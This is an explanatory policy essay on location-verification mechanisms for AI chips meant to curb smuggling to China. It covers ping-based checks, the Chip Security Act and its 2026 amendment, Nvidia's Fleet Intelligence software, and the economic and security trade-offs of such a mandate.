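A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip that helps verify or limit where or how people use it. A government could require one in every new chip, much as the FCC required tuners in new televisions. The proposal closest to becoming law concerns smuggling. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade these restrictions by buying chips in other countries and sending them on. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to forward $2.5 billion of chips to China, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

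### How a chip can show where it is

The main technical method, ping-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server checks the signature, which only that key could have produced, and measures how long the exchange took.

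Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company is allowed to use a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is nearby in Singapore. A reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer over real cables.

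A smuggler can't make a chip look nearer by tampering with the connection, because interference only adds delay. He would have to copy the key into a device near Singapore or persuade the server to accept a false result. The more likely error is that an honest owner's chip fails the test. A chip in Johor might take 25 milliseconds to reply over a slow network, and a chip in storage would not reply at all. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

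The method also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. A separate Commerce Department rule on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Researchers have proposed mechanisms that would control much more than location. One would stop a chip from working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence code. Another, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to check that the owner was following agreed rules. These mechanisms would require new hardware, and Congress has been moving away from them.

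### What Congress is close to requiring

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, would have required a location check on every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga tried to attach a version to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

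| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies location | Any mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Accepted methods | For the Commerce Department to choose | On-site audits, attestations by trusted companies, ping-based checks, or others |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
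| Stronger features | Study of workload checks and of ways to alter smuggled chips | Study of improvements, but no instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rule unduly burdens American competitiveness and other conditions hold |

The 2025 bill was close to a receiver-capability mandate because it required a capability in each product. Under the 2026 text, the Commerce Department could instead accept an inspector's count of the chips in a data centre, which requires adding nothing to the chips. The amendment also states it does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

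In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the committee's version for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill the racks. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound and applies equally to the June text.

The Senate's defence bill included the measure by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final package, and the text had changed little, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

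### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that its chips "do not and should not have" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or backdoors, which would give someone hidden access. Its main reason, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), was that hackers could also use these features.

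The bill's opponents have also questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and had nothing in writing, so his word alone would not settle whether tracking is feasible.

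Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, which became generally available in May 2026, is better evidence. An operator installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid reports that the software works with Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre chip, and that on the newer two it can also use cryptography to confirm a chip's identity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software uses communication delays to help assess location, much as a ping-based check would.

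On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, and Nvidia also planned physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refused. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

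The announcement is strong evidence that tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who control the servers and can refuse to install the software or try to feed it false data.

### A harm to others more than a deadlock

A UHF tuner became useful to its owner once enough other households had one, whereas a location check on an AI chip mainly benefits people other than the chip's buyer and seller.

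Suppose a check costs a manufacturer $100 a chip, including support and a few lost customers, and reduces the expected harm to other people from smuggling by $300. The manufacturer saves $100 by leaving the check out, whether or not its competitors include one. The television market in the earlier example had two stable outcomes, but the chip market here has only one, in which no manufacturer includes the check.

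A tuner rule can expire once people want the tuner anyway, but a location rule for AI chips has to last as long as the harm it addresses. If Congress repealed the location rule after ten years of full compliance, manufacturers would have the same reason to leave out the location check as they had at the start.

Location software can also be useful to a chip's owner, so the contrast is not absolute. Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for operators to keep an inventory and find faults, and someone running thousands of chips might well want that. The government could also reward manufacturers for including the feature. Both versions of Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A manufacturer would want to include a $100 location check if it allowed a sale worth $5,000 in profit that the government would otherwise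 have blocked.

The 1962 argument that a rule for all companies removes the competitive penalty applies better to AI chips, but a chip rule would bind only some competitors.

### Who the rule would bind

The television laws controlled sales to American buyers, so a Japanese manufacturer had to include the tuner or give up the American market. The Chip Security Act would control exports to foreign buyers, who can look for another supplier. American export rules already cover some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. But American officials can't easily inspect a Chinese factory, and they have little power over a Chinese company selling Chinese-made chips at home.

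Huizenga's amendment addresses this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to compare foreign and American chips every year and allowing it to waive the requirements. Before granting a waiver, the department must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security interests, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of uncovered foreign chips. It must also send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. These conditions make the waiver hard to use, which protects the rule from lobbying but could leave American companies at a disadvantage for some time.

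Enforcement is easier in one respect than it was with televisions, because only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips and most of them rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The amendment puts the duty on designers and exempts companies that only make chips to someone else's design. This is sensible because the designer controls the firmware (the basic software stored on the chip) and usually knows the first customer.

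The exemption for chips in the United States could matter more. A smuggler can buy chips from an American dealer and ship them abroad illegally, and someone who ignores the export rules will also ignore a rule about adding a location check before export. Audits of foreign data centres would not close this gap. But standard products would largely close it, as with the 1962 Act's gap for sales within a single state, because Nvidia would probably ship the same firmware everywhere, including the location check.

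### Owners with a reason to cheat

Families that had no use for a UHF tuner ignored it, but smugglers have a strong reason to defeat a location check on a chip. A chip rule therefore needs stronger security than any tuner rule did.

A security check is more effective if an attacker has to repeat the work of defeating it for each chip. Suppose a smuggler makes $10,000 on each diverted chip. If defeating the check takes $15,000 of skilled work per chip, smuggling no longer pays. If a single $5 million effort finds a software flaw that works on every chip, the smuggler recovers the cost after 500 chips. Software is cheaper to add and update than special hardware, but more exposed to this second kind of attack. Huizenga's amendment would rightly have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale.

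Someone must also act when a chip stops replying. Without a kill switch, the chip would keep working in its new location. The amendment allows the department to require a report if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Officials could then inspect the data centre, prosecute the company or refuse it further chips. Refusing further chips could be a powerful threat against a business that plans to expand, since it will need many more, but would do little against a shell company that a smuggler set up for one order.

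### Carrying over the design choices

A single date for every designer's new chips would avoid the problems of the digital tuner rule's 50 per cent step. Huizenga's amendment, however, lets requirements vary "by geographical region and by party". Stricter checks in countries where smuggling is common would focus effort where it matters most, but applying them to one designer more than another would bring back the competitive disadvantage that a mandate is supposed to remove. Any differences should therefore depend on the buyer rather than the seller.

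The FCC began with the largest televisions because a tuner added the smallest percentage to their price. The same order suits AI chips even better. The most powerful chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a $100 check adds well under 1 per cent, and they are also the chips governments most want to track.

A rule also needs a measurable standard of performance. The word "adequately" in the 1962 Act caused years of dispute, and "reliable verification" could do the same. The Commerce Department would have to decide how precisely a check must locate a chip, how often chips must be checked, and how many errors are acceptable. The error rate matters because smuggling is rare compared with ordinary network trouble. Suppose officials check a million chips, 1,000 of which are in the wrong country. A test that catches all 1,000 but also fails 1 per cent of the others would produce about 11,000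 alerts, and only one in eleven would be a smuggled chip. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alerts genuine.

Huizenga's amendment at first limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. This resembles the 1980 ruling that the FCC could not set a noise limit beyond existing technology. But the amendment also provides for yearly studies of better mechanisms and gives the department up to two years after each study to require them. Manufacturers would still have a reason to report slow progress, but they couldn't count on a court to treat the first rule as permanent.

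Companies could escape the digital tuner rule by selling screens without tuners. Chip designers have a comparable option because export limits depend partly on technical thresholds, and a company can design a chip to fall just below them. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American limits. The 2025 bill covered chips in certain export categories and their successors. The 2026 text adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which makes it harder to avoid by changing a specification. But it excludes chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a seller might describe a powerful chip as a workstation product. A test based on how buyers use the chips would be safer.

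Finally, a location check needs a working service, just as a tuner needs stations. Even a chip with a secure key proves little about its location if the nearest landmark is 3,000 kilometres away, and some countries may restrict the transfer of data to servers abroad. The government should therefore decide who runs the landmarks and have them working before the first deadline. If Nvidia verified its own customers, it would risk losing a sale each time it reported one. Private control over the encryption of ATSC 3.0 broadcasts raises a similar objection.

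### How quickly old chips become a small share

A new rule would spread through AI chips much faster than the tuner rules spread through televisions. Suppose the total computing power in use grows *g*-fold each year, every new chip complies, and nobody retires an old one. The old chips' computing power then stays the same while the total keeps multiplying, so

non-compliant share after *t* years = 1 ÷ *g*^*t*

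| Years after the rule | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Growth of about threefold a year is in line with recent estimates for AI chips, and the other columns show how the result changes at different rates. At threefold growth, the non-compliant share halves every seven or eight months. After the UHF rule, the share of homes without a set that could receive UHF took five years to halve.

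Non-compliant chips could remain numerous even after their share of computing power became small. If 5 million were in use when the rule began, they would make up 1.2 per cent of all computing power after four years, but all 5 million would still be there and as powerful as before. Someone who needed 50,000 chips would have to find only 1 per cent of them. If better software halved the computing power needed for a given task every year, the old chips could also do sixteen times as much after four years.

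How much old chips matter depends on the danger a government wants to prevent. If it wants to stop a rival from building the most advanced AI systems, old chips become less of a worry each year, because those systems will need far more computing power than old chips can supply. Old chips are a greater concern if the government fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a weapon, because the computing power needed for that capability may fall.

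Huizenga's 2026 text moved the deadline from 180 days to a year, which would let the non-compliant stock grow by a further 75 per cent if growth is as fast as *g* = 3. Rehman criticises the longer deadlines and notes that the department could act sooner.

The table assumes that the rule covers every new chip. If a fraction *f* of new computing power escapes it, because the chips are Chinese or smuggled from the start, then

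non-compliant share = *f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *g*^*t*

If 10 per cent of new computing power is outside the rule (*f*) and total computing power triples each year (*g* = 3), the share outside the rule after five years is 10.4 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent if the rule covers every new chip. After little more than two years, the new chips outside the rule would have more computing power than all the old ones. Covering more of the new chips therefore soon matters more than anything the government does about the old ones.

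Old chips are also easier to bring under a rule than old televisions were. An analog set needed a converter box, but Nvidia can offer its tracking software for chips it has already sold. If operators installed such software on 60 per cent of the 5 million old chips, 2 million would remain without it. These would probably include most of the chips already smuggled, since their owners would not want to install it.

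### Security, foreign sales and misuse

Nvidia has a strong security argument against kill switches. If one company or government could disable millions of chips remotely, a thief who stole its credentials could do the same. Hospitals and air-traffic systems, as well as AI companies, use Nvidia's chips. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's security chief cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip designed to give the government access to private conversations.

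The argument is weaker against a location check. Signing a random number does not let the server control the chip. TechSpot reported that the early version of Nvidia's tracking software could not disable chips or change how they behaved. Still, any program on a server can have flaws, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. By its terms, the amendment does not direct officials to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. That limit is useful if an independent party tests for it.

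The effect on foreign sales is harder to judge. Some industry groups fear that buyers will avoid chips that report to an American company or agency. *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) also mentions new compliance costs and reporting duties for Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replies that location checks would let the government approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia, and that without them it must either block many legitimate exports or accept more smuggling.

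That reply depends on the government loosening its export rules. The bill would require only recommendations, so companies would certainly bear the cost of the checks but might never get the benefit. Congress could make the bargain more credible by writing easier licensing for verified chips into the law.

Distrust of American chips does not depend on a mandate either. In 2025, when no such law existed, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The new rule probably puts sales outside China most at risk. According to Eastland, Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026.

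The most serious long-term objection is that governments could misuse location checks. The Center for AI Safety says that ping-based checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. This is reasonable for the ping itself, which reveals little beyond the chip's approximate distance from the landmark. But Huizenga's amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A future administration could use that record to pressure an ally's companies in a trade dispute.

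Such a system is also easier to extend once it exists. The FCC used a law passed for UHF to require digital tuners forty years later, and a government with a working location check could likewise ask for limits on what the chips compute. The amendment's language on kill switches and geofencing gives only partial protection, because it says the Act does not direct the department to require them but leaves the department's other export powers intact. Congress could forbid those features outright, restrict who may see the location records, and require new legislation before officials collect anything more than location.
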